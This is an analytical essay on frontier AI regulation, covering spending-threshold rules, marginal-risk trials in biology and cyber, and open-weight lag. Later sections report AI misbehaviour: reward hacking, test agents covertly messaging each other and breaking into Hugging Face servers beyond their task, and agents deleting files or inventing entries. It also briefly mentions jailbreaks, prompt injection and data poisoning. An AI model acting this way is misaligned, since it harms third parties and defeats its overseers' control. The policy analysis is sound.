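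Someone who opposes regulating the model can still argue that the law can stop an attacker at other points. Wang and colleagues describe a "risk chain" for biological weapons. An attacker begins with an intention and an idea, turns the idea into data such as a pathogen's genome, makes a live organism from the data, and then has to grow, test and spread it. To make the organism, the attacker usually has to obtain materials and laboratory equipment from somebody else. A government can require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA, license researchers who handle dangerous organisms, and make laboratories secure their stocks.

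These checks are part of the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan favour. They don't rely on the attacker fearing the law, because the duty falls on suppliers and laboratories, which have premises, customers and licences to lose and will mostly comply. Honest users also keep access to the model's full capabilities.

How well this works depends on what AI changes. If a model only makes biological knowledge easier to obtain, Wang and colleagues expect the physical obstacles to remain largely intact. Safeguards that depend on secrecy, such as removing the methods from a published paper, would be weakened much more. They worry more that AI could find ways to make a weapon from ordinary materials that no supplier screens. It might also combine several stages into one, or make failed attempts cheap enough for an attacker to try many more times.

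Computer attacks give regulators fewer places to intervene. An attacker may need little more than a computer, an internet connection and a capable model, and buying any of these doesn't look suspicious. The company running the model is often best placed to notice an attack because it can see the requests. Requiring it to watch for attacks would leave the model available for everything else, but the duty would fall on the developer, not the attacker. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody else sees the requests.

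## Regulating the developer instead of the model or its uses

A law that makes an AI company watch its own service for attackers regulates the company's conduct. In July 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed putting duties of this kind at the centre of frontier AI law. They call this entity-based regulation because the law would apply to a business entity. Nobody would have to decide beforehand which of the company's models were dangerous, or list what customers may do with them.

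### A billion dollars a year

The proposal's sample wording covers developers that spend heavily on research aimed at AI models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people, or better. A developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on this research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A bank that spent $2 billion on fraud-detection software would not be covered. A start-up that had raised $3 billion and planned to spend half of it on such research this year would be covered before it released anything.

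The spending figure is only an example, and lawmakers could choose another or count only spending on computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies develop frontier systems. They argue that legislators without technical training can follow those companies' budgets, which change more slowly than the models do, whereas thresholds based on training computation soon go out of date.

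A company might try to escape regulation by splitting a $3 billion budget among four subsidiaries, so that each spent $750 million. Banking regulators already check whether the same people control several firms, and the two authors think the trick would be obvious in such a small industry. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can also game thresholds for individual models if the rules let them leave out discarded branches of their work. An annual research total is harder to shrink this way, since a failed experiment is still research spending.

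### What a regulator would examine

Some dangers do not come from any one model's properties. A company might guard a powerful research secret so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might fail to vet its staff and hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. It might also use a model internally to trade on financial markets. Ball and Ramakrishnan add the case of a company that has a very capable AI agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with it. Testing either one alone might reveal little to worry about, but the two together could be dangerous.

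A light version of the law would require a company to disclose how it trains and tests its models, guards against insider threats and supervises important internal uses. A stricter version could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspection. The two authors don't choose among these options and say they might disagree about the details.

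The spending trigger also avoids discouraging developers from looking for dangerous abilities. A law that applied only to developers who had found such an ability would give them a reason not to look, whereas the spending trigger covers a company whatever it finds. This matters for precaution because officials rely on a model's developer for much of the evidence they need to compare its risks with its benefits.

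### Banks and drugs

American regulators supervise many banks and insurers as institutions, but approve medicines one product at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to when the risk can change. Once a manufacturer has shipped a batch of pills, hardly anything it does will make them more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

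A chatbot that runs on its developer's computers is more like the bank's product. Somebody may discover a new jailbreak a week after release, or hide text on a web page that tricks an AI agent into revealing its user's private data. An attacker may also have planted material in the training data that makes the model misbehave months later. These attacks can work even on a model that couldn't help with a weapon. Testing before release can't rule them out, which is a good argument for continuing supervision.

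But bank and drug regulation overlap. Financial law also has rules for particular products, as the two authors acknowledge, and drug regulators also inspect companies. A reader replying to Ball on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, points out that the US drug regulator checks procedures against prescribed standards of good manufacturing practice, and asks what an inspector would check at an AI company. Bank supervisors have long-established measures, such as a bank's capital, but there is no equally settled measure of how well an AI company protects its research secrets or supervises its own AI agents.

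### The release decision remains

The spending trigger removes part of the overbreadth problem. The law covers a company because of how much it spends, so no official has to label a model or a use dangerous before the duties begin. Someone who drafts a letter with the company's chatbot has no forms to file, and a hospital doesn't lose a tool merely because the law covers its supplier.

This advantage exists only if the duties are light. If the law required developers to hold an operating licence, suspending a company's licence could take every model it sells off the market, which would be broader than a ban on one model.

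The trigger also doesn't settle whether a particular model may go on sale. Suppose a covered company reports that its new model can guide a novice through part of the work of growing a virus, and that its safety classifier blocks nine in ten such requests. The law may let the regulator learn this earlier, but the regulator still has to decide whether to allow the release, demand a better classifier or stop the model. That decision requires the same estimates of harm and lost benefits as a rule on models would. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) consider "safe enough" extremely difficult to define, and warn that developers may tune their models to pass required tests without making them safer.

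Ball returned to the subject in June 2026 with *What Should Be Done*, an essay on Hyperdimensional arguing that a supposedly voluntary federal testing programme had become a system for approving each release. According to a summary by SmarterX, he complained that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a model cleared. He proposed that government-certified independent auditors check each company against its own published safety framework. Companies would then know the standard in advance, but readers on Hyperdimensional called it circular to judge them by standards they had written themselves. One reader noted that Ball had conceded the point and expected standards to converge with experience. Another insisted that somebody, presumably the government, must still decide who gets the most advanced capabilities.

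A commentary in Fortune defends outside auditors by comparing them with financial auditors, since public companies can't certify their own accounts. But financial auditors often make mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a report by their US regulator, which found that the share of audits with deficiencies rose to 40% in 2022.

Even a good assessment may have no effect on a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a federal testing framework under which testers could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the testers missed a deadline.

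### Three test cases

The spending trigger gives very different results from a rule that applies to any model with a dangerous ability.

| Case | Trigger: $1 billion of research spending | Trigger: a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| A small firm cheaply copies a leading model's abilities | Not covered | Covered, if somebody finds the ability |
| A large developer publishes an open-weight model | Developer covered; small firms that alter the model are not | Covered if it has the ability, but nobody can recall the copies |
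| A large firm releases a harmless model | Firm covered, perhaps with nothing extra to do for this model | Not covered, once tests show it is harmless |

A small firm might spend $20 million training a model on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. That is a fiftieth of the threshold, so the law would not cover the firm even if its model were as dangerous as the original. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier could become dangerous, and admit they have no very good answer. If only a few firms were making such models, a separate law could cover them. Otherwise a government might restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but they think this would endanger personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in the resilience of critical infrastructure, a position close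 to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

A law could add the cost of developing the original model to the copier's spending total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends counting "teacher" models used for distillation but not open resources, so a firm that copied a freely published model might still avoid regulation. A regulator could also require the leading company to watch for customers who collect its model's answers in bulk. But if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that others can match the best models within months, firms the law doesn't cover will soon have each new ability. The spending trigger is therefore more useful for early warning of a danger than for containing it.

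An open-weight model is covered at first if its developer's spending meets the threshold. The developer might have to test the model, protect it during training and disclose the decision to publish it. After publication, the developer no longer controls the model, and a small business that removes the safeguards spends too little to be covered. The comparison with banks no longer fits, because the published model is like pills that have already shipped, except that strangers can make it more dangerous later. A foreign developer may also be beyond the regulator's reach even if it spends several billion dollars.

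Whether to allow publication is thus the most important decision in this case, and the trigger doesn't help regulators make it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggest a strict form of proportionality that would help. Open models would generally be exempt. A regulator could restrict them only by showing that they materially increased marginal risk (the risk beyond what people could already do with other tools), that milder measures were inadequate, and that the restriction was narrow.

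The proposal works best when a new model is harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models. Between reports, it would have to disclose only major decisions, such as one likely to substantially increase a model's capability or the risk of severe harm. An improved model for transcribing dictation could go on sale immediately, without anyone having to decide whether it was a new model or a modified old one. If the law required a public document on how each model should behave, the company's existing document might already cover the new model.

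The weak point is that the company judges first whether a decision is major. If it wrongly thought the model harmless, the regulator might hear nothing until the next report. A regulator could respond by demanding approval for every release, but that would delay the harmless transcriber along with the dangerous models. Arnold and Bernardo offer a milder option, in which some of the obligations attached to a model could end after months of use without it contributing materially to the harm in question.

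### Mixed triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss designs that combine model-based and developer-based regulation. A statute could cover every developer that had trained at least one model with 10²⁶ operations, or with $100 million of computing, and regulate the whole company's conduct. They think this approach could be a sensible intermediate step. Alternatively, a statute could cover developers that have both a large model and a large budget, or those that have either. California and New York already use both computing power and revenue to distinguish large developers from small ones, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*.

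None of these combinations would catch the small copying firm, which has neither a huge budget nor a huge training run. Covering it would probably require a trigger based on the system's abilities. In a note, the two authors consider covering any developer whose system clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities, though they would do so cautiously because experts disagree about which abilities those are and what would count as evidence of them. Such a trigger would also give developers a reason not to test for those abilities. Closing the largest gap in the proposal would therefore bring back much of the difficulty that the spending test was designed to avoid.

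### Objections to targeting companies

Some of the main objections predate the proposal. Arnold and Bernardo wrote in April 2025 that the special challenges of these models come from the models themselves and not from their creators, who vary considerably. They preferred thresholds of training computation combined with other tests. That June, a working group convened by Governor Newsom warned that thresholds based on a developer's properties "may inadvertently ignore key players", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The example was the number of employees, a poor measure of what a company can build. Research spending is a better measure, but the copying firm shows that it may also miss key players.

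Investors have objected more to the choice of threshold than to targeting large companies. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup*, Perault and his colleague Guido Appenzeller suggest that revenue would identify start-ups better than computation or training costs. A revenue test would miss a company that spent $1.5 billion of its investors' money before its first sale, even though its research could already be dangerous. According to 24/7 Wall St., the investor David Sacks objected in October 2026 that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually cover much smaller companies, but said some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies".

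Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a reply to a different post by Ball about independent auditors, objects to treating AI as a single thing. AI has several layers, and if lawmakers merge them, any risk can seem to justify sweeping oversight. A statute that gave officials general authority over a company could have the same effect. One that listed particular activities, such as testing and staff vetting, would give officials less room to expand their power.

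Curl and Rozenshtein share Perault's worry that the cost of compliance favours large firms. A $1 billion threshold mostly avoids this by exempting small firms, but a company that crossed it would face all the duties at once, so a company close to the threshold might hold back its research to stay below it. Arnold and Bernardo recommend tiers, so that a smaller developer might have to report on its models but not run the same tests as the largest developers.

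## How much danger a model adds

A regulator can use a spending threshold to choose which companies to watch, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to release. That decision depends largely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Removing instructions from a chatbot protects almost nobody if a criminal can find them in a library.

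People who disagree about precaution often start from different guesses about how much danger a model adds. Ritchie expects the most capable models to add a great deal, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect much less. Since 2025, researchers have replaced some of the guessing with measurements.

### Estimating the difference

A policy brief on open-weight models, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, recommended judging them by their marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) turned that recommendation into a framework with six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists:

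1. Name the threat, including who might do what to whom.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. Find out what existing defences already stop.
4. Produce evidence of how much the model adds.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For invoice fraud, an analyst would start with how much money criminals steal without the model, by writing fake invoices by hand and getting them past existing filters and accounting checks, which catch many of them. The danger the model adds is the extra money stolen once criminals can use it, which may be much less than the total stolen with its help.

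The added danger varies by threat. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024), which introduced the framework, judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws, partly because defenders could use AI too. It judged the risk to be considerable for fake intimate pictures of real people, where good defences seemed hard to build. It also found that many earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of the framework's steps.

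How much danger a model adds also depends on the baseline. The policy brief allows a comparison with older technology or with closed models. A new open-weight model might add a lot of danger compared with a search engine but none compared with a chatbot that anyone can already use. For a decision about release, the most useful baseline is what attackers would use instead if the regulator blocked the model.

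Policy writers have adopted the idea of measuring added danger faster than testers have. Arnold and Bernardo's test for restricting open models relies on it, and the July FRONTIER text uses a version of it. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm will follow, since users may later fine-tune away a model's protections. Frontier models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes any test result less reliable.

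### Novices in a laboratory

The largest biology trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 76 of them could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Neither group received any training except in safety.

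Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

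This result is only moderately reassuring about novices using 2025 models. The researchers had planned for about 19% of participants to finish without AI and 40% with it. Because so few finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It also didn't test obtaining the materials or setting up a laboratory, steps where an attacker might get stuck regardless of the model's help.

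Bad advice from the AI may explain part of the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, so laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) managed the hands-on part, compared with 21% of the original 56. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the others, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect.

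Laboratory skill may also be a weaker barrier than many people assume. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to biological misuse require only basic skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half the internet-only group taught themselves to grow cells, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. But if people can learn from videos, the danger without AI is higher than experts thought, and the model accounts for a smaller share of the total danger.

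### Work on paper, and work by experts

AI makes a much bigger difference when novices work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each worked under one condition. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, and with AI they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. On many problems, the models did better alone than novices did using them.

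The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus if they used AI instead of the internet alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as making success almost five times more likely, but odds are not the same as likelihood. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did, or 2.7 times as many. That would still be a large effect, though a workable plan is only part of an attack.

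The evidence about experts is newer and more worrying. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected users. In one test, Anthropic took 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy and asked its models to predict which would still assemble a working outer shell. Using reasoning alone, Mythos 5 did better than a specialised program for analysing proteins. Gene therapists need this ability, but Anthropic warned that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

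The result is limited evidence of marginal risk. Shell assembly is the simplest trait of its kind to predict, nobody measured how well human experts predict it, and every Anthropic model tested since Claude Sonnet 4.6 also beat the specialised program. Much of the ability was therefore not new. Mythos 5 differed mainly in its judgement, because its performance held up when the testers supplied potentially misleading data, while the older models' performance fell.

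Another exercise tested whether the model could replace scarce expertise. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat every team with one. Graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 days without AI. There were only six teams and none worked without the model, so the results are weak evidence of how much it helped.

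Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for replacing world-leading experts on new weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The model rarely produced new ideas, and in a separate trial on harmful scenarios, every plan had critical gaps. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) said that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The published tests cannot establish this claim about marginal risk, because they mostly compare the model with human experts, specialised software and Anthropic's own earlier models.

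Experts also matter because a trial of novices would miss much of the models' recent progress in biology. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tests no longer reveal anything about new models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hardest tasks. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models and helped to run the laboratory trial, wants similar trials with teams of experts, though it expects them to be substantially harder to carry out.

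Even a precise measurement of how much AI helps people would not measure the risk it adds. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This would make sense if novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk, since multiplying that quarter by five and leaving the rest unchanged doubles the total. A model that helped experts as much could have a very different effect, because there are fewer experts but each is more likely to succeed.

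### Finding and exploiting software flaws

In computer security the gains are easier to see, partly because a model can carry out much of an attack itself. AISI found that models could complete just over 10% of apprentice-level security tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. The length of the tasks they could finish alone, measured by the time an expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. In September, Anthropic reported that its newer models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, had the strongest overall computer security abilities of any it had released.

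These tests measure what a model can do under favorable conditions. Breaking into one of AISI's simulated company networks requires 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, but the network has no staff trying to stop the intruder, so a bank's network would be harder to break into.

In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that language models improve on the older flaw-finding programs, but ask why this improvement should require extraordinary measures when society adapted to the earlier ones. A possible answer is cost. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Researchers had it turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A skilled attacker might have done this without AI, but such attackers are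 far fewer than the people who have $1,000 to spend.

The same abilities help defenders. Anthropic says its Mythos models have helped selected organisations to secure critical software. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against a break-in by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

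Both may be right about different victims. The marginal risk of a model that finds software flaws could be negative for a browser maker that repairs its code within days, because the model would prevent more attacks than it enables. It could be high for a hospital whose software hasn't been updated for years. Averaging the two would give a poor estimate of the risk to either.

### How far open-weight models trail

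If attackers can soon get the same ability elsewhere, restricting one company's model only delays them. Several groups have estimated the delay by finding which earlier closed model a new open-weight model matches. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, lists the matching models but not the delay, so the CAISI figures below are the approximate time between the models' release dates.

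| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Computer security | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |

AISI estimates that the gap in computer security was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and thinks it has since narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure is at the upper end of that range, but the two used different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again. The ability to carry out the most difficult attacks may take longer to spread. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 achieved the most severe outcome on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models,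 with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. These security estimates do not show how soon dangerous biological abilities will spread.

A short lag reduces both the harm a restriction prevents and the benefit it gives up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would cause 10 units of extra harm and 15 units of benefit every month, and that an open-weight equivalent will arrive in six months. Withholding the model prevents 60 units of harm and gives up 90 units of benefit. After that, the public has the abilities either way. If the lag were a year, both figures would double, and the restriction would still give up more benefit than the harm it prevented.

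The comparison changes if most of the harm would come in the first weeks, before anyone had fixed the flaws the model could find. A head start for defenders, as in the earlier hospital example, could then prevent harm far greater than the benefits lost. AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for this reason. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), though two weeks is not long for a hospital to update its software.

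A rival's closed model may shorten the delay further if it has the same ability and weaker safeguards. The comparison with rival models became important when the United States restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A rule that covered every developer in one country would avoid the problem among domestic developers, but it would not stop foreign developers from publishing their models' weights.

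### From a measured ability to a restriction

A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge indicates a hazard. To justify a restriction, officials also need to know whether the model gives attackers something they lack, whether its absence is what was stopping them, and whether the restriction would keep it from them long enough to matter.

This changes the expected harm, H, in the earlier invented example, where a ban was better than a targeted safeguard only when H exceeded 950. Suppose attackers using a model would cause 1,000 units of harm, but would cause 900 of those units anyway with other tools. The model adds only 100 units, so H is 100 rather than 1,000, and the safeguard is better than a ban. A ban would lose 100 units of benefits, while the safeguard would leave a total loss of 15.

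The evidence supports restricting the whole model when the added harm is very large, no comparable tool is available, and nothing narrower would remove enough of the danger. The clearest case would be publishing the weights of a model that could replace the few experts able to design a new pathogen, because nobody could undo the publication. Even then, a regulator could forbid publication but let the developer offer the model through its own service, so people could keep some of its benefits.

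If the developer keeps control of the weights, the same ability usually supports a narrower restriction, such as blocking the dangerous part of biology for everyone except vetted researchers. Whether such safeguards work has to be tested separately, and if they fail badly, there is again a case for restricting the whole model. For software flaws, defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers, so the measurements mostly support giving defenders early access. The 2025 laboratory trial alone would not justify withholding a general-purpose model from novices, but it would justify another trial with newer models.

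Officials will often have to act before the next trial is finished. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and its sessions lasted eight weeks, during which METR counted four new frontier model launches. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial finds a serious problem with a closed model, the developer can tighten its safeguards. METR accepts that this does not work for irreversible releases. That is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it offers the model as a service.

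### When small additions accumulate

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large change. Suppose each of twelve successive models raises the chance of a successful attack by 10% over the one before. No single release looks alarming, but after the twelfth, the chance is more than three times what it was at the start (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1). To notice this, a regulator would also need a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet alone in 2022.

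The fixed baseline shows how much danger has built up, but using it to judge the twelfth model alone would be misleading. Withdrawing that model would reduce the current risk by only about 9%, because the eleventh would still be available. The accumulated danger is a better argument for measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, or for a standard that applies to every model above some level of ability.

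A similar problem arises when several companies release equally capable models at the same time. Each can truthfully say that its own model adds no danger, because attackers could use a competitor's, and a regulator who accepted this argument from all of them would never restrict any of them. The regulator should also ask what would happen if all the companies had to meet the same condition. If attackers would then lose an important ability, a common rule could be justified even though restricting any one company would achieve nothing. If the ability is already available in published weights, a common rule would come too late to remove it, and only better defences would reduce the risk.

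## Dangers that rules on use cannot reach

Laboratory trials and hacking tests measure how much a model helps somebody who wants to do harm, but a model can also do harm that nobody intended. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. A law against using AI to attack other companies would probably not have prevented this, because no person had decided to attack Hugging Face or told the agents to do so.

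### Misalignment and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it competently pursues something its developer or user didn't intend. Suppose a housing office tells an AI agent to reduce the number of open complaints, and the agent closes them all unread. The agent has followed the instruction literally without doing what anyone at the office wanted.

Most misalignment is about this serious, and the office can switch the agent off and reopen the complaints. Loss of control is much worse, because the system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. It requires ability and opportunity as well as misalignment. For example, an agent would need to get hold of computers its operators didn't know about and keep running there after they shut down the original.

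### A tendency that arises in training

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. They set the model a task, score the result automatically, and adjust the weights so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, so a model can learn to score well without doing what was intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect the same targets over and over and never finished the race.

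Today's models do it on much harder tasks. OpenAI set one agent to recreate a piece of software. The agent found a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface, used it to read the original program, copied that program into its answer and received a high reward. Related behaviour, such as searching for hidden files and inspecting network settings, became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the July attack, and the training then reinforced it. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the attack would not have happened without this reinforcement.

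Useful training can also have unwanted effects. OpenAI trains some agents to divide up work through an approved messaging tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool found other ways to exchange messages during training, and the company believes the training in teamwork led to this.

A rule on uses would bind nobody while a model is still in training, because the model has no customers yet. Once it had customers, the law could hold them responsible for what the model did, but only the developer could retrain it. The developer couldn't comply with a ban on harmful tendencies, since no known method guarantees a model without them. It could comply with a duty to look for them during training, correct the ones it found and keep a record. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a model's tendencies are hardest to determine during training, so a regulator could reasonably demand a careful search, but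 not a model free of harmful tendencies.

### A model that its developer uses internally

The July attack began as a test of how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. At least some of those 198 were impossible because of faults in the test. Stuck agents started looking for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave one another messages through a shared piece of software.

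METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for clues about how an automated scorer would judge their answers. Most had already got the right answers by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check their method. It didn't, so the attack didn't improve their scores. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, while others declined.

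The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a monitoring tool. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed models reaching the internet. The monitoring tool raised another alert in June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

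In this case a rule on uses could bind OpenAI, which was the user as well as the developer. OpenAI could also have complied, because it already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the working that the model writes out before it acts. They covered most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim may be a little generous, since the company had improved its monitoring with the attack in mind, and an alert only helps if the staff act on it. Still, the precaution was available, and the burden of taking it would have been far smaller than the harm from the attack.

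### Whether internal deployment counts as a use

Someone who favours rules on uses can reasonably argue that they could cover this case, because running a hacking test is a use of a model. Without affecting chatbots, the law could list hacking tests alongside hiring and lending, and require anyone who runs one to isolate the computers, watch the agents and stop when a monitor raises a serious alert.

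This argument is mostly right about internal deployment, but it changes what counts as a rule on use. Rules on hiring or credit start from the purpose of the use. Here the purpose was good, since regulators want developers to find out how well their models can hack, and the harm happened because the agents departed from it. A legislature would have to regulate how carefully a company runs a model, whatever the purpose. It would also have to say which models need such care, since some, such as spam filters, do not. That would probably depend on what the model can do or how large its developer is, so the rule would be partly a rule on models or developers.

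The argument would also be difficult to extend to training. The first improvised message appeared in May, during a training run, before anyone had put the model to use. A legislature could define training as a use, but then almost anything anyone did with a model would count as one, and rules on use would no longer be distinct from other rules.

Existing law covers some of these dangers, but punishments and lawsuits come after the harm. American computer crime law mostly punishes people who break in intentionally, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have done. A civil claim, however, can rest on carelessness. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the attack on the company's lack of safeguards. The case may eventually establish what a careful developer should do.

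### A fault the customer cannot detect

Suppose an accountancy firm buys an AI agent to reconcile its clients' books. In one job out of 2,000, the agent invents an entry to make mismatched figures match. A rule on uses would bind the firm, but if the firm tried the agent on 100 jobs before relying on it, it would have a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A developer that ran 10,000 test jobs and checked the answers properly would expect to see the fault five times, and would have a better than 99% chance of seeing it at least once.

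The firm can still partly protect itself by keeping backups, letting the agent suggest entries but not post them, and having someone check a sample. Such precautions work best when the damage is easy to see. The AI Incident Database lists reports that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of the files in a start-up founder's home directory. A backup would have solved most of that problem. An invented entry that looks real is harder to catch, because checking every entry would use up much of the time the agent saved.

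The law can fairly require customers to take ordinary care, but they can't meet a duty to find a fault that shows up only across thousands of jobs. If the law made a firm liable for such a fault anyway, the firm would have to get a guarantee from the developer or stop using AI for its accounts. A large bank might be able to negotiate a guarantee, but a two-person firm almost certainly couldn't.

### What tests and real incidents have found

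The accounting fault is invented, but METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 real cases of similar behaviour, in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, which matters because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, experts dispute whether experiments in which models try to deceive their developers predict what models will do in ordinary use.

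| Where METR found the incidents | Number | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' abilities | 18 | Tests |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models | 21 | Mostly real use, METR believes |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | Mostly real use, METR believes |
| Companies that reported anonymously | 2 | Not stated |

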